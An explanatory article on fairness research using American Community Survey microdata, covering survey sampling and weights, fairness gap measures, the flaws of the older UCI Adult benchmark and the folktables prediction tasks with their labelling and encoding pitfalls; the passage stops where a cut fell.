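# Fairness-aware learning on the American Community Survey, and why fairness research keeps returning to census data

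## What is the American Community Survey, and what is a fair classifier?

The American Community Survey (ACS) is a household survey that the US Census Bureau runs continuously. Its questions cover income, work, schooling, housing and family life. Fairness-aware learning is the branch of machine learning that builds and tests prediction models meant to treat demographic groups, such as women and men or Black and white people, fairly. The survey is useful for this research because the Bureau publishes a sample of the individual answers, without names or addresses, for anyone to download. A researcher can train a model to predict from these records whether a person earns above some amount, then check whether the predictions are worse for one group than for another. Since 2021, most of this work has used folktables, a software package that turns the records into ready-made prediction tasks.

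### The survey

The ACS grew out of the census. The United States has counted its population every ten years since 1790, and Congress wanted more than a headcount from the start. In the twentieth century, the Census Bureau split its questions between a short form and a long form, which only part of the population had to answer. The ACS replaced the long form after the 2000 census and has run continuously since 2005, according to the Bureau's *American Community Survey Information Guide*.

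The census, taken every ten years, tries to reach everyone but now has only a few questions, which cover age, sex, race, Hispanic origin, how the members of a household are related, and whether they own or rent their home. It no longer covers income, jobs or education, so anyone who needs that information has to use the ACS or another survey. The ACS covers more than 40 topics but reaches only a small sample of people.

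The Census Bureau samples addresses rather than individuals. About 298,000 addresses enter the sample each month, for a yearly target of 3,576,000 including Puerto Rico, according to the Bureau's methods filing, *Supporting Statement B*. An address has roughly a 1-in-480 chance of selection in a given month and should not be selected more than once in five years. The Bureau first invites each household to answer online, then sends a paper questionnaire if it does not. After about eight weeks, the Bureau assigns interviewers to a subsample of the addresses that have not answered, in most places between a third and a half of them. The final response rate for 2024, weighted to allow for this subsampling, was 81%. The Bureau separately samples residents of "group quarters" such as college dormitories and nursing homes.

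Answering the ACS is compulsory because the survey counts as part of the decennial census, according to the Census Bureau's *Top Questions About the Survey*. An archived page from 2008, the Bureau's *What is the Survey?*, puts the maximum fine for refusing at $5,000. Some members of Congress have objected to the requirement. When the Bureau made answering optional in a 2003 test, the response rate fell by 20.7 percentage points, as the Congressional Research Service's *The American Community Survey* (2013) reports. The Bureau estimated that a voluntary survey would need 3.7 million addresses a year instead of the 3 million then planned to stay equally reliable, at an extra cost of $59.2 million a year. The requirement helps anyone training a model on the records, because people who volunteer for surveys may differ from people who don't, and a higher response rate leaves less room for that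 difference to affect the data.

The Bureau also conducts the Current Population Survey (CPS), which is easy to confuse with the ACS because both ask about work and income. The CPS is far smaller, with about 60,000 households, each of which has eight monthly interviews over 16 months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*. It is used mainly to produce the official monthly employment and unemployment figures, so its questionnaire covers work in more detail, and its interviewers are trained to explain what counts as being in the labor force. The ACS has less of that detail but provides figures for smaller areas. For example, it has figures on people born abroad for counties and towns, while the CPS's yearly income supplement has them only down to the state level, according to the Census Bureau's *Comparing the American Community Survey and the Annual Social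 and Economic Supplement*. UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people that was long the standard benchmark in fairness research, comes from the 1994 CPS.

### The published records

Most people see ACS data as tables, which give figures such as the number of workers in Pittsburgh who commute by bus. These tables are of little use for training a model, which requires one row per person. Those rows come from the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS), files containing the answers of individual people and households.

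The Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) includes a few sample rows, one of which describes a 22-year-old woman in Pennsylvania who travels to work by bus or trolley. Each of these facts is a code in a column, with 42 for the state, 2 for female and 02 for the means of transport. The transport column is blank for two other members of her household, a boy of 14 and a woman of 71, because the question applies only to workers. All three share a serial number, which lets a researcher attach facts about the home to each person. A full person record has about 250 variables and a housing record about 200. To turn the data into a prediction task, a researcher picks one column to predict and some of the others to predict it from.

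The PUMS contains about two-thirds of the responses that the Bureau collects. It comes in two versions:

| | One-year file | Five-year file |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | about 1% | about 5% |
| Contents | one year's sample | five one-year samples combined |
| Population it represents | that year's | the average over the five years |

The five-year file pools five separate annual samples rather than following the same people over time. Pooling provides more respondents, which helps most with small groups in small states, but the results describe a five-year period rather than a single year. The 2020–2024 file, for instance, mixes answers from the first year of the pandemic with answers from four years later. A study of change between years therefore needs the one-year files.

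Neither version shows exactly where anyone lives. The smallest area in the files is the Public Use Microdata Area, or PUMA, which holds roughly 100,000 people. The Bureau also replaces extreme incomes and ages with a substitute value, swaps a small number of records between neighboring areas, and randomly adjusts some people's ages. For home values and property taxes, which anyone could look up in public records, it publishes figures generated by a statistical model, according to the Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2020-2024)*.

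On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, issued an order on how its statistical agencies may protect privacy. It allows only coarsening (rounding, grouping and reporting in ranges) and withholding data, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a critical account by the Association of Public Data Users. Swapping, random adjustment and modeled values are neither, so future PUMS files may have to change.

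The order has already delayed the one-year tables for 2025, which normally would have appeared in September 2026 and came out on October 29. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by a Connecticut data organization, compared a sample of those tables with earlier years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail. That is reassuring about the tables, but it doesn't show what will happen to the individual records, which carry a greater risk of identifying someone. As of late October 2026, the latest one-year PUMS was the 2024 file, which the Census Bureau (2025) published on December 4, 2025. IPUMS, a project that redistributes census records to researchers, had no release date for the 2025 file. The Census Bureau (2026) expects to publish the five-year estimates for 2021–2025 in January 2027.

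### Person weights

Every person record has a person weight, in the column PWGTP, which is the number of people in the population that the record represents. A one-year file includes about one person in a hundred, so the average weight is near 100. In a five-year file, the average is near 20.

Individual weights differ widely from the average, mainly because the Bureau samples some places much more heavily than others. In 2024 it sampled 15% of addresses in the smallest jurisdictions, where a smaller share would yield too few answers to describe the place, but only 0.45% in some large urban and suburban tracts. Before any further adjustment, each sampled address represented about 7 addresses in those small jurisdictions and about 220 in those tracts. The weights vary even more because the Bureau follows up with only some of the households that don't respond.

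To build each PUMS weight, the Bureau first multiplies the record's weight in the full survey by a factor that makes up for the records left out of the public file. It then adjusts the weights repeatedly within each PUMA until their totals come close to the published ACS figures for age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and household type. Finally, it rounds each weight to a whole number.

To estimate how many people have some characteristic, a researcher adds up the weights of the records that have it. A share is one such sum divided by another:

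share = (sum of weights of people with the characteristic) ÷ (sum of weights of everyone in the group)

The files also include 80 alternative sets of person weights. Repeating a calculation with each set shows how much the answer would vary from one sample to the next. The Census Bureau leaves users to judge whether their results are statistically significant.

### Classifiers and the three gaps

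A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns one of two answers. In the best-known ACS task, it predicts whether a person's income is above a set amount. The true answer is the label, and "positive" means the answer of interest, here a high income. Most classifiers first compute a risk score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the label is positive. The name comes from uses such as credit and medicine, but researchers use it even when the predicted outcome is good. The classifiers then compare the score with a threshold, often 0.5, and predict positive for anyone at or above it.

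Questions of fairness arise when people differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. Discrimination law or ethics forbids treating people unequally because of these attributes. Groups often differ in their base rate, the share of the group whose true label is positive, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in the field.

Two rates describe how a classifier performs within a group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that it finds. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. For two groups A and B, the three standard measures of unfairness are:

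- Demographic parity gap = | share of A predicted positive − share of B predicted positive |
- Equal opportunity gap = | TPR of A − TPR of B |
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of | TPR of A − TPR of B | and | FPR of A − FPR of B |

Each measure has drawbacks. The demographic parity gap doesn't depend on the labels, which is an advantage if they reflect past injustice, as incomes do where employers underpaid women. But when base rates differ, even a classifier that makes no errors has a demographic parity gap, and closing it requires deliberate errors. The equal opportunity gap is zero for an error-free classifier, but using it means accepting the labels as they are. It also doesn't count false positives, so a developer could close it by making positive predictions too freely in one group. The equalized odds gap also compares false positive rates, which would expose this tactic but makes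 the gap harder to close.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A classifier predicts who is a high earner in two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High earners (base rate) | 400 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
| High earners found | 280 | 140 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 |
| Predicted positive | 360 (36%) | 180 (18%) |
| True positive rate | 280 ÷ 400 = 70% | 140 ÷ 250 = 56% |
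| False positive rate | 80 ÷ 600 = 13.3% | 40 ÷ 750 = 5.3% |
| Correct predictions (accuracy) | 800 (80%) | 850 (85%) |

The demographic parity gap is 36 − 18 = 18 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is 70 − 56 = 14 points. The equalized odds gap is also 14 points, because it is the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the difference in false positive rates, which is 8 points.

The classifier is more accurate for group B, but it misses 44% of the high earners in that group, against 30% in group A. In group B it misses 110 high earners and raises 40 false alarms, for 150 errors in all. In group A it misses 120 and raises 80, for a total of 200. The number of misses is similar, but group B has far fewer high earners, so each one is more likely to be missed. Accuracy hides this because it also counts the people who are not high earners, and they make up more of group B. A classifier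 that answered "no" for everybody would be right about 75% of the time in group B and only 60% in group A.

### Calibration against equal error rates

This classifier treats the groups identically in one respect. Of the people it marks as positive, 280 of 360 in group A and 140 of 180 in group B are high earners. Both come to 78%, so a positive prediction is equally reliable in both groups. The corresponding property of a risk score is calibration. A score is calibrated within a group if it matches the observed frequencies there, so 70% of the people in the group with a score of 0.7 are high earners.

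Calibration sounds like a minimum requirement, and so does making errors equally often in both groups. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can do both. The proof takes only a few lines. Call the group's base rate p. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group must equal p. Now let a be the average score among the group's actual positives and b the average among its actual negatives. These play the part of the true and false positive rates for a score that has not yet met a threshold. Positives make up a fraction p of the group and negatives the rest, so

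p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to b = (1 − a) × p ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose that a, the average score of high earners, is 0.6 in both groups. Then b, the average score of everyone else, has to be 0.27 in group A, where the base rate is 40%, and 0.13 in group B, where it is 25%. People in group A who are not high earners therefore get scores twice as high, on average, as their counterparts in group B. The two values of b can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if a is exactly 1, which means perfect prediction.

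The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a developer adjusts the decisions for group B until its error rates match those of group A, so that in each group 70% of high earners are found and 13.3% of the others are wrongly marked as high earners. Group B then has 175 high earners found and 100 false alarms. A positive prediction is now right 64% of the time in group B and still 78% of the time in group A. A lender, for example, would have reason to trust positive predictions less for group B. Better data and better models narrow the conflict by reducing errors, but they don't remove it until there are no errors left. Which property to give up depends on how the predictions are used and who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

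Methods for reducing the gaps fall into three families, based on when they intervene. Preprocessing methods change the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing methods change the training, usually by adding a penalty or constraint that keeps a chosen gap small. Postprocessing methods keep the trained model and change the thresholds that turn its scores into decisions, often with a different threshold for each group.

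## What was wrong with the older Adult dataset?

UCI Adult is a table of 48,842 people in the United States, with 14 facts about each person and a label showing whether they earned over $50,000 a year. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of datasets, in 1996. They had no fairness question in mind. The dataset was first used in a paper by Kohavi on making a standard type of classifier more accurate, according to a copy of its original notes, the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. Fairness researchers began using it around 2009, partly because it records sex, race and age.

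The other features cover native country, marital status, family relationship, education, type of employer, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses. Education appears twice, once as a name and once as a number. The remaining feature, "fnlwgt", is a survey weight, like PWGTP in the ACS files, and not a fact about the person. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists it without describing it. So 12 of the 14 features carry separate information about a person.

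Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an income above $100 and a survey weight above 1. Of those who remained, two-thirds are men, 85.5% are white and 9.6% are Black.

### Tracing the source

The documentation names the source only as the "1994 Census database". The United States held no census in 1994, and the Census Bureau runs several surveys, so for 25 years users could not look up exactly what the columns meant. They also could not recover the dollar incomes, because Kohavi and Becker had reduced each one to a yes or no.

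Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, the paper that introduced folktables, identified the source. Their first clue was a larger dataset that Kohavi had also helped create. Its page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), names the CPS of 1994 and 1995. They therefore began with the 1994 edition of the survey's yearly income supplement, which they downloaded from IPUMS. It offered more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's 15 columns (the 14 features and the income label), and Adult's documentation gave none of the survey's variable names. For each column, Ding and colleagues went through the same steps:

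1. They searched IPUMS by keyword for survey variables that could be the origin of the column.
2. They used the survey's documentation to work out by hand how each candidate's codes translated into Adult's codes.
3. For every row in Adult, they looked for the closest person in the survey, comparing the candidate variable and all the columns they had already matched.
4. They accepted the candidate only if every row in Adult had an exact match.

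The test becomes harder to pass by accident as more attributes must match. Almost any large survey includes a 37-year-old, but far fewer include a 37-year-old divorced machine operator with a particular education, number of working hours and capital gain. A wrong source would soon lack a match for at least one of the 48,842 rows.

Thirteen of the 15 columns matched. Native country nearly did, and matched exactly once Ding and colleagues recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown". Neither country appears among Adult's listed values, and they could not explain why. The weight column matched no IPUMS variable, although one has a similar distribution. The researchers therefore could not apply Becker's condition on the weight, which probably explains why their reconstruction, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult. Unlike the original, it includes each person's income in dollars.

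### The $50,000 threshold

The median income in 1994 was $26,000, so Adult's $50,000 threshold was almost twice what a typical person earned. Ding and colleagues calculated where the threshold fell in each group's income distribution, and how accurate a standard logistic regression (a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability) was for that group. The second row below follows from the first because, if $50,000 is the 88th percentile for a group, a classifier that always answers "no" is right about 88% of the time.

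| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at which $50,000 falls | 76th | 88th | 89th |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | about 76% | about 88% | about 89% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |

The model is most accurate for Black people and women, which makes it appear to serve them best. Ding and colleagues call this untypical, since models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups. As with group B in the worked example, the accuracy is high because few people in these groups are high earners. The model is about 9 percentage points more accurate overall than always predicting "no", but only 3 or 4 points more accurate for Black people and women. A more powerful model that the researchers trained on IPUMS Adult correctly identified 58% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones.

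*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, gives 93% as the accuracy of always answering "no" for Black people. That is hard to reconcile with the 88th percentile, and it would mean that logistic regression did worse than always answering "no". The lower figure is more plausible, but the problem is serious with either.

### What happened when the threshold moved

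With dollar incomes available again, Ding and colleagues could test how much results depended on the $50,000 threshold. They created a series of datasets from IPUMS Adult that differed only in the threshold, which ranged from $6,000 to about $70,000. On each one they trained a gradient boosted decision tree, a model that adds together small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They used 32,094 people for training and 13,755 for testing, about 7% fewer in total than in the full reconstruction, possibly because they dropped rows with missing values.

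They measured the model's accuracy, its demographic parity gap and its equal opportunity gap, comparing men with women. Then they applied one fairness method from each of the three families:

- Learning fair representations (LFR), a preprocessing method, replaces each person's features with a new description. It tries to make the groups receive positive predictions equally often while keeping as much of the original information as possible.
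- Exponentiated gradient (ExpGrad), an in-processing method, retrains the model repeatedly, changes the penalties according to the gap that remains, and combines the results.
- The postprocessing method sets a separate cutoff for each group.

The goal of all three was demographic parity. Ding and colleagues also ran ExpGrad and postprocessing with equal opportunity as the goal, and got very similar results.

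Their first finding was that closing either gap reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A likely reason is that $25,000 was close to the median, with a large share of men above it and a large share of women below. Giving both groups the same share of positive predictions then means overturning many correct ones. At $50,000 there are fewer positive predictions, so fewer have to be overturned. A researcher who tests a method only on Adult therefore sees its accuracy loss at a threshold where that loss is relatively small.

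The threshold also affected the trade-off between the fairness measures. When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity violation grew steadily as the threshold rose. The two goals can conflict when one group has a larger share of high earners. The percentiles above and the two-to-one ratio of men to women imply that roughly 30% of the men in Adult and 11% of the women earned over $50,000. Suppose a classifier satisfies demographic parity by marking 20% of each group as high earners. It can find at most two-thirds of the high-earning men, but it could find all of the high-earning women. At a very low threshold, nearly everybody in both groups earns more than the threshold, so the conflict mostly disappears.

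The third finding concerns how much anyone can learn from the data at high thresholds. A higher threshold leaves fewer actual positives from which to estimate the true positive rate. For a rate p measured on n people, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the sample leaves plausible, extends on each side by roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a third of the test set is women and 11% of them earned over $50,000, there are about 500 female high earners. With a true positive rate near 50%, the margin of error for that rate is 4.4 percentage points. If the income threshold is raised until only 125 of these women remain above it, the margin doubles to 8.8 points. The interval for the equal opportunity gap is wider because it also includes the uncertainty in the men's rate. Ding and colleagues found that at high thresholds the intervals were too wide to compare the methods meaningfully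 on equal opportunity.

The evidence on LFR is weaker because the researchers tuned its settings at the $50,000 threshold and then used them at every other threshold, so some of its variation may come from poor tuning. ExpGrad ran with its default settings throughout, and the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness still varied.

### Age, coding and purpose

The threshold was the fault that nobody had measured before, but Adult has others. The most obvious is its age. The answers date from March 1994, so a model trained on them learns what education, occupation and marriage implied about income more than 30 years ago. The race column puts Asian people and Pacific Islanders in a single category, which the Census Bureau has since divided in two. All the records come from one year, and no column gives the state where a person lived, so a researcher cannot use Adult to test whether a method that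 works in one place or year works in another.

Some of the dataset's values are missing or inaccurate. Fabris and colleagues report that about 7% of rows have at least one missing entry. The Bureau recorded very large capital gains as $99,999 to protect privacy. People also tend to under-report income in household surveys, which can make the label wrong. For example, someone who earned $52,000 but reported $48,000 counts as a low earner.

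According to the page for the larger Census-Income dataset, Adult's income label came from adjusted gross income, a figure from tax returns that leaves out certain deductions, whereas Census-Income's came from total personal income. The page warns that the two labels may behave differently. The same warning applies to comparisons with ACSIncome, the folktables task meant to replace Adult, because its label also uses total personal income. The Census-Income page also tells users to keep its weight column out of classifiers. Adult's page gives no such warning about its own weight column, "fnlwgt", so a newcomer who trains on every listed feature will include it.

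The task is also contrived, according to Fabris and colleagues, because predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 from their job and education has little social use. The next two most popular fairness datasets have serious faults of their own, but they at least concern decisions that courts and banks make. COMPAS concerns whether criminal defendants are arrested again, and German Credit concerns whether borrowers repay. With Adult, it is hard to say whom a false negative harms, and therefore hard to argue that one fairness measure suits the task better than another.

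### The case for keeping Adult

Adult does have strengths, which Ding and colleagues praise. Trained interviewers collected the answers, the original sample was designed to represent the population, and the Census Bureau documented the survey well. But Adult lacks the ACS's advantage of compulsory answers, because answering the CPS is voluntary.

The best reason to keep using Adult is comparison with earlier work, since hundreds of papers report results on it. Fabris and colleagues add that using a familiar dataset shows that researchers did not invent data to suit their algorithm, but they still advise against drawing broad conclusions from Adult alone. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) goes further, citing both papers as showing that Adult is not appropriate for benchmarking fairness methods at all. The threshold experiment better supports the milder position. It shows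 that results at $50,000 do not carry over to other thresholds, which is a reason to distrust general claims, but researchers can still use Adult to compare how two methods perform on that data. IPUMS Adult would improve such comparisons because it lets researchers report several thresholds while staying close to the original.

Adult is still widely used. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used it and found that it and German Credit were the most common datasets. That count reflects years of earlier publications, but new papers still use Adult. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses it as one of four benchmarks, none of them from the ACS. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (November 2026) calls it "arguably the most studied benchmark dataset". That paper found few real datasets for tasks with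 more than two possible answers, so it built a three-way label from Adult's income and education columns.

Other recent papers pair Adult with ACSIncome. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses Adult alongside 2018 records from California, and still describes Adult as coming from the "1994 US Census". *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) adds records from California, Texas and New York, and keeps the threshold at $50,000 to match Adult. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) sets the ACSIncome threshold at the median, about $38,000. The two 2026 papers also use different versions of Adult, the first with 46,033 people and the second with 47,621, so even their results on Adult may not be directly comparable.

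## What prediction tasks were built from the survey?

Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the ACS records to replace the Adult dataset, and released them in 2021 through folktables, a free Python package. The tasks are to predict whether a person has a high income, public health insurance, the same address as a year earlier, a job, or a long commute. Each task consists of a filter that selects which people to include, a set of columns to use as features, and a column to predict, according to *DiffLTM* (2026).

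### The five tasks

The table describes each task using the 2018 national data. The constant guess assigns everyone the more common answer, so a useful model has to beat its accuracy.

| Task | Positive label | People included | Features | Number of people | Constant guess | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, usually worked at least 1 hour a week, income above $100 | 10 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
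| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 19 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Aged 19 to 34 | 21 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Civilian, employed and at work | Aged 17 to 89 | 17 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16, civilian, employed and at work | 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

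To get these accuracies, Ding and colleagues took at most 100,000 people from each state, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. The table shows the number of people before this cap. California has 195,665 people in ACSIncome, according to TIB's *ACSIncome*, a catalog entry from a German research library, so the cap excludes almost half of them.

The accuracies are rough reference points because the models ran with default settings. Elsewhere in the paper, Ding and colleagues report 80.8% and 81.7% for gradient boosting on the 2018 ACSIncome data, with other settings and without the cap. A new method that beats 79.7% by one percentage point may therefore be no better than a tuned version of the old method.

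The tasks differ greatly in how much a model can learn. Gradient boosting beats always guessing the most common answer by about 22 percentage points on ACSEmployment and 17 on ACSIncome, but by only 2 on ACSMobility. Logistic regression gains just 0.1 points on ACSMobility, so it probably predicts that nearly everyone stayed at the same address. A classifier that gives almost everyone the same answer has small gaps between groups even if nobody has tried to make it fair, so a small gap on ACSMobility is weak evidence that a fairness method works.

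Each task takes its features and label from the same survey response, so none is a forecast. In ACSMobility, for example, the model uses a person's current job, income and commute to infer whether they moved during the previous year.

### Why the filters are there

ACSIncome, the replacement for Adult, uses almost the same filter and keeps the $50,000 threshold. About 37% of the people in ACSIncome earned more than that, compared with 24% in Adult.

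ACSPublicCoverage leaves out people aged 65 or over because most of them qualify for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The income limit is meant to focus the task on people with low incomes, but it applies to each person's own income, not the household's. Someone with no earnings who is married to a high earner is therefore included, and the task has no household income feature to distinguish that person from someone in a poor household.

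ACSMobility covers only young adults because, in the general population, guessing that everyone stayed at the same address from one year to the next would be right more than 90% of the time. Among young adults, that guess is right 73.6% of the time.

For ACSTravelTime, Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 20 minutes because that was the national median in 2018. The two classes are still uneven, partly because a commute of exactly 20 minutes, a natural number to round to, counts as short. Always guessing the more common class is right 56.3% of the time.

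The ACSEmployment filter is supposed to limit the task to adults, but the published count of 3,236,107 people is too high for that. A one-year file holds about 1% of the population, which was roughly 327 million in 2018, so the count covers nearly everyone in the file, including children. It is unclear whether the accuracies were also computed on data that includes children. Including them would make the task easier, since a model can learn from age alone that a six-year-old has no job.

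That mistake is easy to make. *Auditing Bias* (Chodrow, 2025), a college course exercise, builds an employment task from Michigan's records without any filter. It keeps all 99,419 people in the state's file and counts the children as not employed. A student who wants to study adults has to add the age filter.

### 255 datasets per task

Ding and colleagues provide each task for every year from 2014 to 2018 and for 51 places, which are the 50 states and Puerto Rico, but not the District of Columbia. This makes 255 datasets per task. Each task also has a national version that combines all the places.

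The datasets vary widely in size. California's ACSIncome data for 2018 has 195,665 people, while Utah's has 16,337 after the cleaning in *Where to Intervene?*. Small states are a particular problem for fairness research because it depends on the size of the smallest group. Chodrow tells students not to test for racial bias in Vermont, where the data include too few Black people.

An example from Wood's *folk*, a version of folktables for the programming language R, shows that a gap can be based on very few people. A logistic regression trained on Delaware's 2014 income data has an equalized odds gap of 26 percentage points between Black and white people. The gap comes from the true positive rates, which are 34.1% and 59.9%, respectively. A rate of 34.1% would correspond to 14 out of 41 people, a sample small enough that the margin of error is about 15 points in each direction. Ding and colleagues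 warn that testing on data with few members of a group can create the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

### From download to arrays

A researcher who uses folktables goes through these steps:

1. Choose a survey year, the one-year or five-year file, and person or household records.
2. Choose one or more states. The package downloads the Census Bureau's files and loads them as one large table. Michigan's 2018 table has 286 columns, many of them alternative survey weights.
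3. Apply a task to the table. The package removes the people whom the task's filter excludes and keeps only the columns that the task needs.
4. Receive three arrays. One holds the features, one holds the labels as true or false, and one holds each person's group. The same position in all three refers to the same person.

A task is a short list of settings, which the R version displays in full for ACSIncome:

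| Setting | What it controls | Value in ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Columns the model can use | Age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, birthplace, household relationship, weekly hours, sex, race |
| Target | Column to predict | Total personal income |
| Target transform | How the target becomes a label | True if above $50,000 |
| Group | Column that defines the groups | Race |
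| Filter | People to include | Adult's conditions |
| Postprocessing | What happens to blanks | Replaced with −1 |

To change the income threshold, a user copies the task and replaces 50,000 with another number. To define a new task, the user fills in the whole list. For example, the documentation of folktexts, a companion package for testing language models, includes ACSMilitary, which uses 11 features to predict whether a person has ever served in the military. Labels can also be numeric. *DiffLTM* adds ACSLabour, whose target is the logarithm of a person's wage. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024) describes a student contest to predict income from 21 features, including disabilities and English ability.

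In the standard settings, race is both the group variable and a feature, so a model trained on ACSIncome uses race directly unless the researcher removes it. Chodrow removes it, while the R example keeps it. Two studies that use ACSIncome can therefore differ in whether the model has race as an input, which may affect every gap they measure.

Second, the package has no official split between training and test data. Ding and colleagues recommend cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into several parts and test on each part in turn. Papers that use a single random split may test on different people, even if they use the same state and year.

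The arrays also leave out the person weights in the original files, so results describe the sample rather than the population unless the researcher adds the weights back. The links between household members are missing too, as *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) points out. A random split can put a woman in the training data and her husband in the test data. They share an address, and often a moving date, so the test data for ACSMobility is less independent of the training data than it looks.

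### Labels that can mislead

**ACSEmployment.** The survey's employment column has six codes:

| Code | Meaning | Label in ACSEmployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian, employed and at work | Employed |
| 2 | Civilian with a job but not at work | Not employed |
| 3 | Unemployed | Not employed |
| 4 | Armed forces, at work | Not employed |
| 5 | Armed forces, with a job but not at work | Not employed |
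| 6 | Not in the labor force | Not employed |

Only people with code 1 get a positive label, so a teacher on parental leave and a soldier on active duty both count as not employed. Because military service is one of the features, a model can learn to predict that people on active duty have no job. The folktexts *Dataset Card* describes the task as predicting whether someone is "an employed civilian", which matches the labels for soldiers but not for people on leave. This matters for fairness if some groups are more likely to be on leave or in the armed forces, because a model that correctly predicts they have jobs would be marked wrong.

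In **ACSMobility**, the positive label means that a person stayed at the same address, although the name suggests the opposite. Ding and colleagues define the label correctly in the main text, but in an appendix they introduce the task as predicting whether a young adult moved. The *Dataset Card* also describes it as predicting a change of address.

The confusion affects some fairness measures but not others. The equal opportunity gap depends only on the actual positives, which here are people who stayed, so a reader who thinks they are people who moved will draw the wrong conclusion about who is affected. The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps stay the same if the two labels are swapped. For example, if a model predicts that 80% of one group and 70% of another stayed, it predicts that 20% and 30% moved, and the demographic parity gap is 10 points either way.

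The filter for **ACSTravelTime** keeps employed people who work from home, even though the survey records no travel time for them. The label is positive only when travel time is above 20 minutes, so they count as having a short commute. A model can easily recognize them because the means-of-transport feature has a code for "worked at home". As more people work from home, more of the model's accuracy comes from identifying them rather than predicting commutes.

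### Codes that look like quantities

Most of the columns contain numbers, but many of those numbers are category codes whose size has no meaning. The first person in the R package's sample of Delaware data is a 25-year-old woman with occupation code 5400, birthplace code 17 and household relationship code 16. Relationship code 16 means that she lives in an institution, such as a prison or nursing home. Code 15 would mean that she lives in a household with people she isn't related to.

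Logistic regression treats category codes as quantities unless the researcher prepares the data. It multiplies each feature by a single weight, so if higher occupation codes raise the predicted chance of a high income, code 5400 always raises it more than code 110. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own yes-or-no column. In ACSIncome, this produces 529 columns for occupation and 224 for birthplace.

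Ding and colleagues used one-hot encoding for their reconstruction of Adult, but for the accuracies in the table above they rescaled all the features as if they were quantities. Chodrow's exercise and the R example do the same. *DiffLTM* avoids this problem by treating occupation and birthplace as categories, while *Where to Intervene?* merges the occupations into six groups. Merging them makes the data more manageable but discards most of the differences between jobs.

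Gradient boosting handles the codes better because it can split their range in many places, for example by treating occupations from 3000 to 3300 separately from the rest. This may explain part of its advantage over logistic regression in the table. The gap is largest, at 7.6 percentage points, on ACSTravelTime, which depends heavily on codes for places and occupations. Gradient boosting can also pick up combinations of features that logistic regression misses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the encoding.

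Blanks cause a similar problem. A blank usually means that a question did not apply, and folktables replaces it with −1. In ACSMobility, for example, one feature records whether a person is a grandparent living with grandchildren. The survey leaves it blank for everyone under 30, which is most of the task's age range. Logistic regression treats −1 as a number below 1, the code for "yes".

### Location as a feature

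Two of the tasks include where people live among the model's inputs. ACSPublicCoverage includes the state, which is reasonable in a national model because states have different rules for public insurance. ACSTravelTime includes the state, the PUMA where the person lives and a similar code for the place of work.

The state and PUMA codes cause problems when a researcher trains a model on one state and tests it on another. Everyone in the training state has the same state code, so the model learns nothing from it. The PUMA codes are worse, because states reuse the same codes for different areas. A model that has learned that people in area 100 of one state have long commutes will apply this to area 100 of another state, an unrelated place. Part of any drop in accuracy between states may therefore come from the codes rather than from real differences in how people commute.

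The same can happen between years. *Estimating Residential Displacement in the Central Puget Sound Region* (2026) notes that the area codes in the 2021 file follow the 2010 census, and those in the 2023 file follow the 2020 census. Anyone who extends ACSTravelTime to recent years has to match the areas first or remove the codes.

### A mismatch between rows

Researchers who need information that the three arrays lack, such as a person's exact income, have to return to the original table, where it is easy to match people incorrectly. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) used ACSIncome to study how to divide a limited budget fairly. This required incomes in dollars, which Osei looked up in the original table by row number.

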